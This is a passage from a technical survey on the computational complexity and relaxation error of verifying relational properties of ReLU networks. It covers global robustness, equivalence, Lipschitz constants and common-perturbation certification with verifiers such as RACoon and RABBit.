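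2. The input relation is linear. The tuples of the form $(w_1 \cdot z + b_1, \dots, w_k \cdot z + b_k)$ make up an affine subspace, and Gaussian elimination describes it with at most $k$ linear equations in $x_1, \dots, x_k$ alone.
3. The answers agree. Every $z$ gives an allowed tuple with the same sum, and every allowed tuple comes from some $z$. The property fails exactly when the network is positive somewhere.
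4. Restricting every input to $[-1, 1]$ changes nothing. With zero biases, a violating tuple remains violating when scaled down.

Together with the certificate argument, this proves that the $k$-execution query is coNP-complete for a network of one neuron, so the hardness comes entirely from the copies and the relation between them.

The positivity theorem itself comes from a problem about graphs, which also shows what the hard queries look like. Take a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights $w_{ij}$. The problem is whether one can split the nodes into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have a positive total weight. The 2024 paper gives each node a number $z_i$ and uses the network

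$$f(z) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,|z_i - z_j|.$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so in the relational version each edge takes two executions of the single neuron.

A triangle with weights $w_{12} = 2$, $w_{13} = -1$ and $w_{23} = -3$ needs six executions. Separating node 1 from the other two cuts edges with a total weight of $2 - 1 = 1$. The corresponding input $z = (1, 0, 0)$ gives $f(z) = 1$, so it is a counterexample to the claim that the sum never exceeds 0. The other two splits give $-1$ and $-4$.

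As a threshold rises from the smallest $z_i$ to the largest, it splits the nodes at each height into those above it and the rest. The value $f(z)$ is the sum of these splits' totals, each multiplied by the distance over which the split applies, so $f(z)$ can be positive only if some split has a positive total. A graph with 30 nodes has more than 500 million splits, and unless P = NP, no method avoids exponential growth in running time on every graph.

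The query is hard only when the inputs are related, the number of copies $k$ can grow, and the relation has many dimensions. If the $k$ inputs were independent, each term of the sum could be maximized separately, in $k$ trivial calculations. If $k$ is fixed, solving $2^k$ linear programs is enough. If a common perturbation shifts all $k$ inputs of the neuron by the same amount, only one number varies and there are at most $k + 1$ regions to check. The theorem therefore rules out a fast method for linear input relations in general, but some particular relations remain easy.

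### Named properties

A named property such as global robustness fixes the form of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, so it could be easier than the general query. Researchers have worked out the main cases separately, under somewhat different assumptions. Two of these cases concern equivalence, which compares two networks on one input rather than two executions of one network. A verifier has to analyse two networks side by side for either kind of property. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) studies ε-equivalence, where the outputs must differ by less than ε. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies Top-1 equivalence, where both networks must choose the same class.

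| Property | Result | Assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | coNP-complete | Any p-norm on the outputs | Teuber and colleagues, 2021 |
| Top-1 equivalence | coNP-complete | Inputs from a polytope | Teuber and colleagues, 2024 |
| Global robustness | coNP-complete | Maximum norm, unbounded input domain | Wurm, 2024 |
| Lipschitz constant at least $L$ | NP-hard | One hidden layer is enough, any $p$ in $(0, \infty]$ | Froese and colleagues, 2026 |
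| Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor | NP-hard | Two hidden layers are enough | Froese and colleagues, 2026 |
| Injectivity of one ReLU layer | coNP-complete | Zero biases, at most two non-zero weights per neuron | Froese and colleagues, 2024 |

**Equivalence.** The 2021 proof starts from a single network with linear constraints on its input and output, and builds a second network that adds a correction to the first network's output. The correction is at least ε where all the constraints hold and smaller elsewhere, so the two networks violate ε-equivalence exactly at the solutions of the original problem. In the other half of the proof, Teuber and colleagues use a violating input as the certificate but don't show that it has a short description. For the maximum norm, guessing the phases of both networks supplies the missing step.

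The proof for Top-1 equivalence needs an extra step, because a violation requires the first network's top class to score strictly lower than another class in the second network. The 2024 paper first proves that the single-network problem stays NP-complete when every constraint is a strict inequality, then reduces that version to Top-1 equivalence.

**Global robustness.** Wurm turns a 3-SAT formula with $n$ clauses into a network. If the formula has a solution, the network outputs $n$ for some input; otherwise, its output never exceeds $n - 1$. An input with every coordinate equal to $\tfrac12$ always gives 0. So two outputs can differ by more than $n - \tfrac12$ exactly when the formula has a solution.

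The proof sets the input tolerance ε to infinity, so any two inputs may form a pair, and the result is that the total range of a network's outputs is hard to bound. The same argument shows that global robustness is also hard to verify for small ε. A solution of the formula corresponds to an input of zeros and ones, which is $\tfrac12$ away from the all-$\tfrac12$ input in the maximum norm. Setting ε to $\tfrac12$ therefore gives the same answers, and rescaling the inputs does the same for any other positive ε.

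For membership in coNP, he builds a network that reads an input and an offset, clips the offset to the allowed range, runs both copies and outputs how far their difference exceeds δ. Global robustness holds exactly when this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero. (The clipping formula in the paper produces offsets up to ε/2 instead of ε, which a factor of 2 corrects.)

**Lipschitz constants.** Wurm also uses the same 3-SAT network to argue that Lipschitz versions of robustness are coNP-hard, but the proof appears to have a gap. It assumes that the output grows linearly from the all-$\tfrac12$ input to a corner of the cube. But a clause with two true literals reaches its maximum value of 1 halfway there, so the slope near the centre can be steeper than the proof allows, even for a formula without a solution.

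Computing a network's Lipschitz constant is hard independently of that argument, because Froese and colleagues (2026) prove it by a separate reduction from clique. Their networks have one hidden layer. If $T$ is the number of nodes plus the number of edges in the clique, the constant is at least $8T^2$ when the clique exists and at most $8T^2 - 8$ when it doesn't. The relative gap shrinks as $T$ grows, so we can conclude little from this result about how hard the constant is to approximate.

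Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard for networks with two hidden layers. Applying a ReLU to the output of a one-hidden-layer network from the positivity problem produces such a network. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An algorithm that approximates the constant within any multiplicative factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would also solve the positivity problem.

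Networks restricted to convex functions are an exception. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, an algorithm can find the Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm in polynomial time, and in the maximum norm with $2^d$ linear programs.

To study how hard it is to decide whether a single ReLU layer is injective, Froese and colleagues (2024) build a layer from a directed graph. The input assigns a number to each node, and each arc becomes a neuron that applies ReLU to the difference between the numbers at its two ends. The order of the numbers determines which neurons are active. If the arcs of the active neurons leave the graph in two separate pieces, all the numbers in one piece can shift slightly without changing any output, so the layer is not injective. Deciding whether some order disconnects the graph in this way is NP-hard.

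The same reduction implies that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm decides injectivity of a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs in time $2^{o(m+d)}$. Trying all activation patterns takes about $2^m$ steps, which leaves little room for improvement in terms of the number of neurons.

The 2024 paper leaves open whether injectivity is still in coNP for networks with several layers. The certificate argument for $k = 2$ seems to show that it is. The certificate for a non-injective network gives the phases of both copies and a coordinate in which the first input is larger than the second. A linear program can then check whether two such inputs have equal outputs.

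### How the time depends on dimension

All of these problems are hard when networks can have any number of inputs, but some real networks, such as those of ACAS Xu, have only a few. With a fixed number of layers and inputs, listing all linear regions takes polynomial time, although the input dimension appears in the exponent. Parameterised complexity can show whether a different method would remove the input dimension from the exponent.

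For the positivity problem with a fixed number of layers, listing the regions is almost certainly close to the best possible method, up to a constant factor in the exponent. In an ICLR 2026 paper, extended that September, Froese and colleagues prove that positivity with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in $d$. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves this problem in time $\rho(d) \cdot M^{o(d)}$, for any function $\rho$.

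Their proof encodes the search for a clique with one node of each of $q$ colours, using one network input per colour. They assign every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. The network contains two kinds of spikes:

- A node spike has height 1 when an input equals the number of a node of that input's colour.
- An edge spike has height 1 when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of two nodes joined by an edge.

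Each spike takes three ReLUs. If the graph contains the clique, its node numbers activate all $q$ node spikes and all $q(q-1)/2$ edge spikes at once, and the output reaches the total. Otherwise the output stays at least 1 below that total for every input. Subtracting a constant turns this into a positivity problem. The network has $q$ inputs, plus one that removes the biases, so the lower bound for cliques also applies in terms of the input dimension.

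Both lower bounds also apply to relational queries. In the one-neuron reduction, the relation dimension $D$ is at most the length of the list $z$, so a query about $k$ executions of a single ReLU is W[1]-hard in $D$. Listing regions takes time on the order of $k^D$ times a polynomial, and under the hypothesis no algorithm can remove $D$ from the exponent.

A small change to the clique construction answers a more direct question, namely whether the number of copies itself has to appear in the exponent. Let $N$ be a network with two inputs and one hidden layer that computes

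$$N(x, y) = p(x) + p(y) + s(x + y),$$

where $p$ has a spike at every node's number and $s$ has one at the sum for every edge. This time colours play no role, and the numbers must also satisfy that twice a node's number never equals the sum of two different ones, as is true of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With $n$ hidden neurons the network has about $n^2$ regions, so single-input queries take polynomial time.

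A query that looks for a clique of size $q$ runs $N$ once on each pair of $q$ shared numbers. This takes $k = q(q-1)/2$ executions, and the input relation requires only that certain inputs be equal. If the graph has a $q$-clique, the sum of the outputs can reach $3k$; otherwise it is at most $3k - 1$. Repeating a node doesn't help, because no node has an edge to itself.

Since $q$ is about $\sqrt{2k}$, no algorithm can answer all such queries in time $\rho(k) \cdot M^{o(\sqrt{k})}$ under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The exponent for $k$ executions must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, whereas single-input queries about the same networks take polynomial time with a fixed exponent. This lower bound is much smaller than the exponent of $2k$ that listing the regions of $k$ free copies would give, partly because the shared numbers keep the relation dimension at $q$.

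More layers make positivity harder to decide. Froese and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that positivity is W[$\ell - 1$]-hard in $d$ for networks with $\ell$ layers, of which $\ell - 1$ are hidden. In their networks, the additional layers evaluate alternating rounds of "and" and "or" in a logical formula.

If the number of layers is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. The digits of one number can encode a list of choices, which the network extracts one layer at a time. A low relation dimension therefore guarantees a manageable number of regions only if the network is also shallow, which matches the exponent $(\ell - 1)D$ in the region formula.

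**Injectivity compared with positivity.** A property that compares two executions can be easier to verify than a property of one. Injectivity compares two executions and positivity concerns only one, but the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm that decides injectivity of a single ReLU layer with $d$ inputs in time $(d+1)^d$ multiplied by a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$. With five inputs, $(d+1)^d$ is 7,776 however many neurons the layer has. For positivity with five inputs and 1,000 neurons, $n^d$ is $10^{15}$. Injectivity is easier here because a layer that isn't injective always maps two different inputs from the same linear region to the same output.

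This advantage disappears in deeper networks. From three layers on, injectivity is coW[$\ell - 2$]-hard in $d$, which means that deciding non-injectivity is W[$\ell - 2$]-hard. The proof hides a positivity problem inside an injectivity problem. Given a network $f$, the 2026 paper adds one input $t$ and builds a network that outputs $x$ unchanged along with

$$h(x, t) = t - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - f(x)).$$

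If $f(x)$ is positive at some $x$, then $h$ rises, falls and rises again as $t$ increases, and it takes the same value at $t = f(x)$ and $t = -f(x)$. For example, if $f(x) = 3$, then $h(x, 3) = 3 - 6 = -3$ and $h(x, -3) = -3$. The new network therefore gives two different inputs the same output. If $f(x)$ is never positive, $h$ always increases with $t$ and the network is injective. Deciding whether these networks are injective is therefore at least as hard as deciding positivity for a network with one layer fewer.

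### Properties that require a suitable second input

The certificate argument depends on the property covering every tuple. Some requirements have a different form:

$$\forall x\ \exists x':\quad \Phi(x, x') \wedge \Psi\big(N(x), N(x')\big).$$

A lender might want every rejected applicant to have some similar profile that the model would accept. A counterexample is then a rejected applicant $x$ for whom the model would accept no similar profile $x'$. The phases of the copy that reads $x$ are no longer enough to prove this, because a checker would also have to rule out every possible $x'$, which is itself a coNP problem.

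For linear relations, verifying such properties is in the class $\Pi_2^P$, one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the problems of the form "for every $a$ there is a $b$ that passes a polynomial-time check", where $a$ and $b$ have short descriptions.

Surjectivity has this form, since every output value must have an input that produces it. But deciding it is only NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, according to the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues. Biases don't affect whether such a network is surjective, and a network without biases reaches every value if it reaches one positive and one negative value. Froese and colleagues believe that the problem might be $\Pi_2^P$-complete for two or more outputs but don't prove it. Wurm shows that the related problem of deciding whether a network is the smallest one that computes its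 function is also in $\Pi_2^P$, and likewise leaves completeness open.

If the query can include any linear relation, $\Pi_2^P$-hardness seems to follow from a standard construction. The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether, for every assignment to a first group of variables in a 3-SAT formula with $n$ clauses, some assignment to the other variables satisfies the formula. $\Phi$ requires $x'$ to agree with $x$ on the first group, the network counts the clauses that $x'$ satisfies, and $\Psi$ requires the count to be at least $n$. The network also needs a bonus term for values strictly between 0 and 1 in the first group, so that such inputs never count as violations. This sketch relies on a free choice of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, so it doesn't settle the surjectivity case.

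## How approximation error grows when copies are analysed together

Relaxations let verifiers avoid much of the exponential search, but they give looser bounds. This often works well for one execution. The same relaxations can give useless bounds on a comparison between executions, even when they give the exact output range of each execution separately.

### One neuron, run twice

Let $y$ and $y'$ be the two outputs in the one-neuron example, where the inputs $x$ and $x'$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and are at most 0.1 apart. The true maximum of $y - y'$ is 0.1. The two copies are interchangeable, so a bound on $y - y'$ also applies to $y' - y$.

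Interval arithmetic puts each output in $[0, 1]$, which is exact. Subtracting the two intervals bounds the difference by 1, ten times its true maximum. A difference of 1 would need $x = 1$ and $x' \le 0$, which the input relation rules out, but the output intervals contain no information about the inputs.

The triangle relaxation keeps the inputs in the problem, so the verifier can add the constraint $|x - x'| \le 0.1$. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the relevant constraints are

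$$y \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad y' \ge 0, \qquad y' \ge x'.$$

The difference is largest when $y$ lies on its upper line and $y'$ on its lower edge, which gives

$$y - y' \le \frac{x' + 0.1 + 1}{2} - \max(0, x').$$

The right-hand side rises until $x' = 0$ and then falls, so the bound is 0.55, reached at $x' = 0$ and $x = 0.1$. This is about half the interval bound but still 5.5 times the true value.

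Bringing the inputs closer together hardly tightens the bound. Even when $x = x'$, where the real outputs are equal, the bound on their difference only falls to 0.5. At $x = x' = 0$, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5, and the relaxation doesn't require both copies to have the same output, so the first can be at 0.5 while the second is at 0.

This problem would never appear in a single-input query, because the triangle's lowest and highest outputs over the whole domain, 0 and 1, are both exact.

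For a neuron with general bounds $l < 0 < u$, the height of the triangle at input $z$ is

$$g(z) = \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} - \max(0, z).$$

It is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals

$$r = \frac{-ul}{u - l}.$$

This is the neuron's residue, the difference that the relaxation still allows between two copies with equal inputs. If the neuron's inputs in the two copies can differ by up to $D$, where $D \le u$, the bound on the output difference becomes

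$$r + \frac{u}{u - l}\,D.$$

Only the second term shrinks with $D$, and the true difference is at most $D$, so the relative error grows as the inputs get closer. At $D = 0.001$, the bound in the example is 0.5005, about 500 times too large. Separate triangles therefore cannot certify any output tolerance below 0.5, however small the input difference.

The residue depends on where zero lies between the bounds. For bounds a distance $w$ apart, it reaches its maximum of $w/4$ when zero is midway between them. For example, the intervals $[-1, 1]$ and $[-0.1, 1.9]$ both have width 2, but their residues are 0.5 and 0.095.

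### Lost links and each copy's own error

The bound on a comparison between copies can be too large for two reasons. The relaxation may allow outputs that a single copy cannot produce. The verifier may also combine outputs that no allowed pair of inputs produces together, because it has lost a relation between the copies. In the one-neuron example, all the error comes from this second source.

The two-neuron network from Swisa and Katz has both kinds of error. It computes

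$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

for $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$, and its true output range is $[-2, 0]$. Suppose two inputs may differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Their outputs then differ by at most 0.2, because the output changes at most twice as fast as the larger of the two coordinate changes.

Interval arithmetic gives each copy the output range $[-2, 1]$, so it bounds the difference between the two outputs by 3, while the true maximum is 0.2. Of the 2.8 excess, 1 comes from the error in each copy's own range, since the output never rises above 0. The other 1.8 comes from losing the links between the copies, since even the exact output range $[-2, 0]$ would allow a difference of 2.

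Triangle relaxations lower the upper limit on the output from 1 to $2/3$. If the verifier still computes the two ranges separately before comparing them, its bound falls from 3 to about 2.67, but the 1.8 of error from ignoring the links between the inputs remains. Tighter single-input bounds cannot reduce that part. Linking the inputs in the linear program reduces it, but the bound is still 1.77.

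Researchers sometimes drop the constraint linking the executions to make a bound easier to compute. Khedr and Shoukry do this in a training penalty that discourages different treatment of similar people. They replace the largest output difference between similar people with a bound on the largest difference between any two people in the domain. That bound can't be smaller than the network's whole output range, so it reaches zero only if the network gives everyone the same output. They report that the penalty still improves fairness more than one based on the neighbourhoods of training points. Only the penalty treats the executions independently, although Banerjee and Singh describe the whole method that way. The verification query keeps the constraint that the two people must be similar.

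### Adding up over neurons

Consider a network with one hidden layer, a single output and output weights $w_j$. If two copies receive the same input, the true output difference is 0, while separate triangle relaxations give

$$\max_x \sum_j |w_j|\, g_j\big(z_j(x)\big),$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the input to neuron $j$ and $g_j$ is the height of its triangle. For a positive weight, the worst case has the first copy's neuron at the top of the triangle and the second's at the bottom. For a negative weight, the positions are reversed. Either way, the heights add up and never cancel.

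In the two-neuron network, the residues are 1 and $2/3$. Both triangles are tallest at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, so the bound for equal inputs is about 1.67. Residue therefore accounts for nearly all of the 1.77 above, and only 0.1 depends on how far apart the inputs may be.

Trained networks have many more terms, and the triangles usually aren't all tallest at the same input, so the weighted sum of all the residues is only an upper limit on the error for equal inputs.

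The same quantity appears in the dual problem that Fukuda and colleagues use to choose where to split. The dual of a linear program is a second optimisation problem, and any feasible solution to it gives a valid bound on the first. Their dual objective is largely a sum of terms for individual neurons. For a neuron that is unstable in both copies, the objective contains $ul/(u-l)$ once for each copy, multiplied by factors computed backwards from the output through the network's weights. Further terms account for the difference between the copies.

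### Adding up over copies

The error depends on how the output relation combines the copies, so adding copies doesn't always increase it. Suppose a property compares the sum of $k/2$ outputs with the sum of the other $k/2$. For the single neuron with equal inputs, the true difference is 0 and the relaxed bound is $k/4$, which is 2.5 for ten copies. If the property instead requires every pair of outputs to be close, each comparison involves only two copies and the bound stays at 0.5.

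The common-perturbation property requires only that at least one of the $k$ images remain correctly classified. An image's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the verifier's lower bound on each margin is within $e$ of the true margin, then the largest lower bound is within $e$ of the largest true margin, so the error doesn't grow with the number of images.

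### Through the layers

Errors from one layer pass through the weights of the next. Let $d_i$ be the largest difference the relaxation allows between the two copies of neuron $i$ in one layer. The inputs to neuron $j$ in the next layer can then differ by at most

$$D_j = \sum_i |W_{ji}|\, d_i.$$

If neuron $j$ is stably active, it passes $D_j$ on unchanged. If it is stably inactive, the difference disappears. If it is unstable, its outputs can differ by up to

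$$r_j + \frac{u_j}{u_j - l_j}\,D_j,$$

or by $u_j$ if that is smaller. Each layer thus multiplies the inherited error by its weights and adds its own residues. This recursion overstates the growth somewhat, because a linear program that covers all layers at once can use constraints that a layer-by-layer estimate ignores.

A chain of single neurons shows how much error can remain even with the full linear program. The first layer computes $h^1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x \in [-1, 1]$, and every later layer computes

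$$h^{m} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h^{m-1} - 1).$$

At every depth the output ranges over exactly $[0, 1]$, and the triangle relaxation finds this range without error. For two copies with the same input, the results are quite different:

| ReLU layers | Relaxed range of one output | Bound on the difference, equal inputs | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[0, 1]$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | $[0, 1]$ | 0.75 | 0 |
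| 3 | $[0, 1]$ | 0.875 | 0 |
| $L$ | $[0, 1]$ | $1 - 2^{-L}$ | 0 |

Each later layer has the upper line $(z+1)/2$, which turns $2h^{m-1} - 1$ back into $h^{m-1}$. The upper limit on the output therefore stays at $(x+1)/2$ for any number of layers. The lower limit stays at 0 until $x = 1 - 2^{-(L-1)}$, where the gap between the limits is largest. With five layers the bound is about 0.97, so linking the inputs barely improves on subtracting separate intervals. The weights in this chain are artificial, and the error may grow more slowly in trained networks.

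Looser bounds can also make more neurons unstable. Suppose the two-neuron network feeds its output $y$ into a further neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5)$. Since $y$ is never positive, this neuron is off for every input and its two copies always agree. But the relaxed range of $y$ extends to $2/3$, so the neuron's computed input range is $[-2.5, 1/6]$ and the verifier must treat it as unstable. Treating it as unstable adds a residue of about 0.16, or 0.42 if the bounds come from interval arithmetic. A copy's own error in early layers thus becomes lost-link error in later ones. Branch and bound may also split on this neuron unnecessarily in each copy.

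### Choosing relaxations jointly

Fast methods such as CROWN keep only one lower line per neuron, $y' \ge \alpha x'$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the one-neuron example, combining this line with the first copy's upper line gives

$$y - y' \le \frac{x' + 1.1}{2} - \alpha x' = 0.55 + \left(\tfrac12 - \alpha\right)x'$$

for $x' \le 0.9$. The result depends heavily on the slope:

- With $\alpha = 0$ the worst case is $x' = 0.9$ and $x = 1$, and the bound is 1.
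- With $\alpha = 1$ the worst case is $x' = -1$ and $x = -0.9$, and the bound is 1.05, which is worse than intervals.
- With $\alpha = 0.5$ the input cancels out and the bound is 0.55, as good as the full triangle.

A verifier that analyses only the second copy would choose $\alpha = 0$, because this gives the exact minimum output of 0, whereas a slope of 0.5 would give $-0.5$. But when the two copies are compared, $\alpha = 0$ gives a bound no tighter than intervals do, so linking the inputs doesn't help. The best slope for the second copy is the slope of the first copy's upper line, so the verifier can't find it by analysing either copy alone.

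### Linking only the inputs

The first relational verifiers for common perturbations did not coordinate these choices. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, wanted to certify the smallest share of a batch of images that stays correctly classified under any one perturbation $\delta$. For each image $i$ and each rival class $j$, they used a single-input verifier to compute a linear lower bound on the correct class's lead over that rival:

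$$a^{(i)}_j \cdot \delta + b^{(i)}_j.$$

They wrote the bound in terms of $\delta$ instead of the perturbed image, so that all images share one variable. A mixed-integer program then finds the perturbation that leaves the fewest images certified. Its binary variables indicate which images are certified and which rival class comes closest on each. The number of these variables depends on how many images and classes there are, but not on the size of the network.

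Zeng and colleagues point out that all of the approximation error comes from the linear bounds, because the solver finds the optimum of the mixed-integer program. Solving the program can't recover the precision that the bounds have already lost inside the network.

Their measurements, averaged over three runs of 100 images, fit this. For a small, normally trained digit classifier and perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, linking the inputs raised the certified share from 52.3% to 63.3%. For the largest digit classifier at the same limit, the share was 0% with or without linking. For a CIFAR-10 residual network, linking raised the share from 51.0% to 54.7% at 1/255, but it was 0% either way at 3/255. In the 0% cases, each copy's own bounds were evidently too loose for linking to help.

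### Tuning the slopes across executions

A year later, Banerjee and Singh built a verifier called RACoon that also links the executions when it chooses the slopes. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $L_i \cdot (x_i + \delta) + b_i$ be a linear lower bound on the margin of image $i$. RACoon starts from the linear program

$$\min\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } j, \qquad L_i \cdot (x_i + \delta) + b_i \le t \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2.$$

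Its solution $t^*$ is the lowest value that the larger of the two bounds can take over all common perturbations. If $t^* \ge 0$, then for every common perturbation at least one image is classified correctly. For fixed lines, this test adds no imprecision, because $t^*$ is non-negative exactly when the lines are enough to prove the property.

The lines depend on the slopes, however, and the linear program treats them as fixed. Banerjee and Singh therefore switch to the dual, which replaces the larger of the two bounds with a weighted average. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are non-negative and sum to 1. For given weights, the worst perturbation moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the average, so the minimum has an explicit formula. For $n$ images it is

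$$G(\alpha, \lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, a_i(\alpha_i) \;-\; \epsilon \sum_j \left| \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, L_i(\alpha_i)[j] \right|,$$

where $\alpha_i$ lists the slopes in copy $i$, and $a_i = L_i \cdot x_i + b_i$ is the bound for the unperturbed image. The executions interact inside the absolute value. If a change to one pixel hurts the first image and helps the second, the two coefficients partly cancel and the penalty shrinks.

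Suppose the perturbation is a single number $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the two lower bounds are $0.5 + \delta$ and $0.5 - \delta$. Each can fall to $-0.5$, so neither image is proved safe on its own. With equal weights, the average of the bounds is $0.5$ for every $\delta$, so at least one bound is always positive and no common perturbation fools the network on both images.

RACoon adjusts all the slopes and weights together by gradient ascent. Every permitted setting gives a valid bound, so stopping short of the best one makes the result looser but still valid. Banerjee and Singh prove that the best joint setting is at least as good as the better of the two individually tuned bounds, because setting the weights to $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ reproduces those bounds.

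RACoon could tune slopes for any subset of the images, but 20 images have over a million subsets, so it narrows the choice. It first removes the images that a single-input verifier can already certify. From the rest it picks at most ten that are closest to being certified, and it limits the size of the subsets. With ten images and subsets of up to three, for example, it would tune 175 subsets. Rival classes add more combinations, $9^n$ for $n$ images with nine rivals each, and RACoon selects among these greedily too. A mixed-integer program similar to the one from Zeng and colleagues then combines all the resulting lines.

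Banerjee and Singh compared three verification methods on batches of 20 digit images or 10 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over ten batches. The table gives the certified accuracy for six of their 14 settings. DiffAI, COLT and IBP are training methods designed to make networks robust.

| Dataset, network and training | Limit $\epsilon$ | Separate analysis | Linked inputs only | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
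| Digits, small, standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Digits, small, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| Digits, large, DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small, standard | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, IBP | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, large, DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Over all 14 settings, linking the inputs added about 3 percentage points on average, and RACoon added another 10. RACoon took up to 12 seconds per batch, compared with at most 3.5 seconds for linking the inputs alone. Both methods were also used to bound how many digits a network could misread in a string of 20 binary digits under a shared perturbation. On one network, the bound fell from 11 with linked inputs to 3 with RACoon.

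Joint tuning can't account for all of those 10 points, because the method with linked inputs doesn't tune its slopes at all. A separate experiment isolates the effect better. On four networks, Banerjee and Singh took a pair of images and tuned the slopes either for each image alone or for both together. Individual tuning failed to rule out a common perturbation on any of the four, even when a linear program linked the tuned bounds afterwards. On one digit classifier, the linear program raised the bound from $-0.2$ to $-0.05$, still below zero. Joint tuning ruled out a common perturbation on all four networks. The sample is small, but in their comparison of RACoon's components, joint tuning without the mixed-integer program also beat individual tuning with it.

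### What tuning cannot remove

Banerjee and Singh cite an earlier proof that optimising the slopes is equivalent to optimising the dual variables of the relaxed linear program. So with the neuron bounds held fixed, even perfectly tuned slopes can at best match the triangle relaxation. In the one-neuron example, that limit is 0.55, or 0.5 for equal inputs.

A convex relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation needs constraints that involve more than one neuron. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example with one execution. The network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, so its output never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 because its constraints on the ReLU use only the difference $x_1 - x_2$. The ReLU's output is also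 never more than $1 - x_2$, and adding this constraint makes the bound exact.

The same approach works across copies. In the one-neuron example, $y - y' \le 0.1$ holds for every allowed pair, and adding it as a constraint removes all the remaining error. Difference variables are a practical way to obtain such constraints. When the inputs are equal, a convex relaxation that treats matching layers jointly can eliminate the remaining error at any depth, because the equality of the two copies is a linear equation that the relaxation can pass from layer to layer.

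Mao and colleagues prove that no convex relaxation of this type is exact for every network, however many neurons it covers. Their first theorem concerns the tightest possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time. In their illustration, the first layer and its ReLUs turn a square of inputs into a set that includes the points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, but not their midpoint $(1, 1)$. Any convex set containing the first two points contains the third as well. The rest of the network computes

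$$|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|,$$

which is 0 at $(1, 1)$ and at least 1 everywhere the network can actually reach. The relaxation therefore gives a minimum of at most 0 when the true minimum is 1. Scaling up the output weights makes this error as large as one likes.

Covering several layers at once doesn't solve the problem in general. If each step of the relaxation covers a fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can construct a network on which it fails. They add layers that pass their values on unchanged, so that no single step can cover both the part that creates the unreachable point and the part that uses it. A relaxation of all the layers together would be exact, but computing its bounds means solving the original verification problem.

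These theorems also apply to properties of two executions. If the input tolerance is at least as wide as the domain, any two inputs form an allowed pair. The largest output difference is then the network's maximum minus its minimum, and any error in the minimum carries over in full to that difference. For tolerances much smaller than the domain, the theorems don't establish how much error must remain. They also prove only that such errors occur for some networks, so a good joint relaxation may still be tight enough for many trained ones.

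Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make the layerwise relaxation exact. One is to add neurons to the network that carry a copy of the input through every layer. This preserves all the information required for an exact relaxation, though computing that relaxation may be intractable. The other is to divide the inputs into convex pieces whose images stay convex at every layer, and bound each piece separately.

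## Splitting cases across several copies

Because the number of cases can grow exponentially, practical branch-and-bound verifiers stop at a time limit, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes. When a property involves several copies of a network, the verifier also has to choose how to divide its limited number of splits among them.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, compare two ways of spending the budget. Suppose the verifier has time for $m$ subproblems and $n$ executions to cover. If it splits all the executions in one tree, with $s$ cases for each, every subproblem combines one case from each execution. There are $s^n$ combinations, so each execution gets only

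$$s = m^{1/n}$$

cases. If each execution has a tree of its own, it gets $m/n$.

With $m = 1{,}024$ subproblems and two copies, a joint tree gives each copy 32 cases, while separate trees give each 512. With five copies, a joint tree gives each 4 cases, and separate trees give each about 205. A joint tree with 1,024 leaves is ten splits deep, so it can split on five neurons in each of two copies, but only two neurons in each of five. Giving each of five copies 205 cases in a joint tree would take about $3.6 \times 10^{11}$ subproblems.

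This comparison assumes that every subproblem takes the same amount of computation, although a joint subproblem needs bounds for all $n$ copies. It also assumes that the verifier divides its splits evenly among the copies, but for some comparisons it is better to put all ten splits into one copy.

### When splitting one copy is enough

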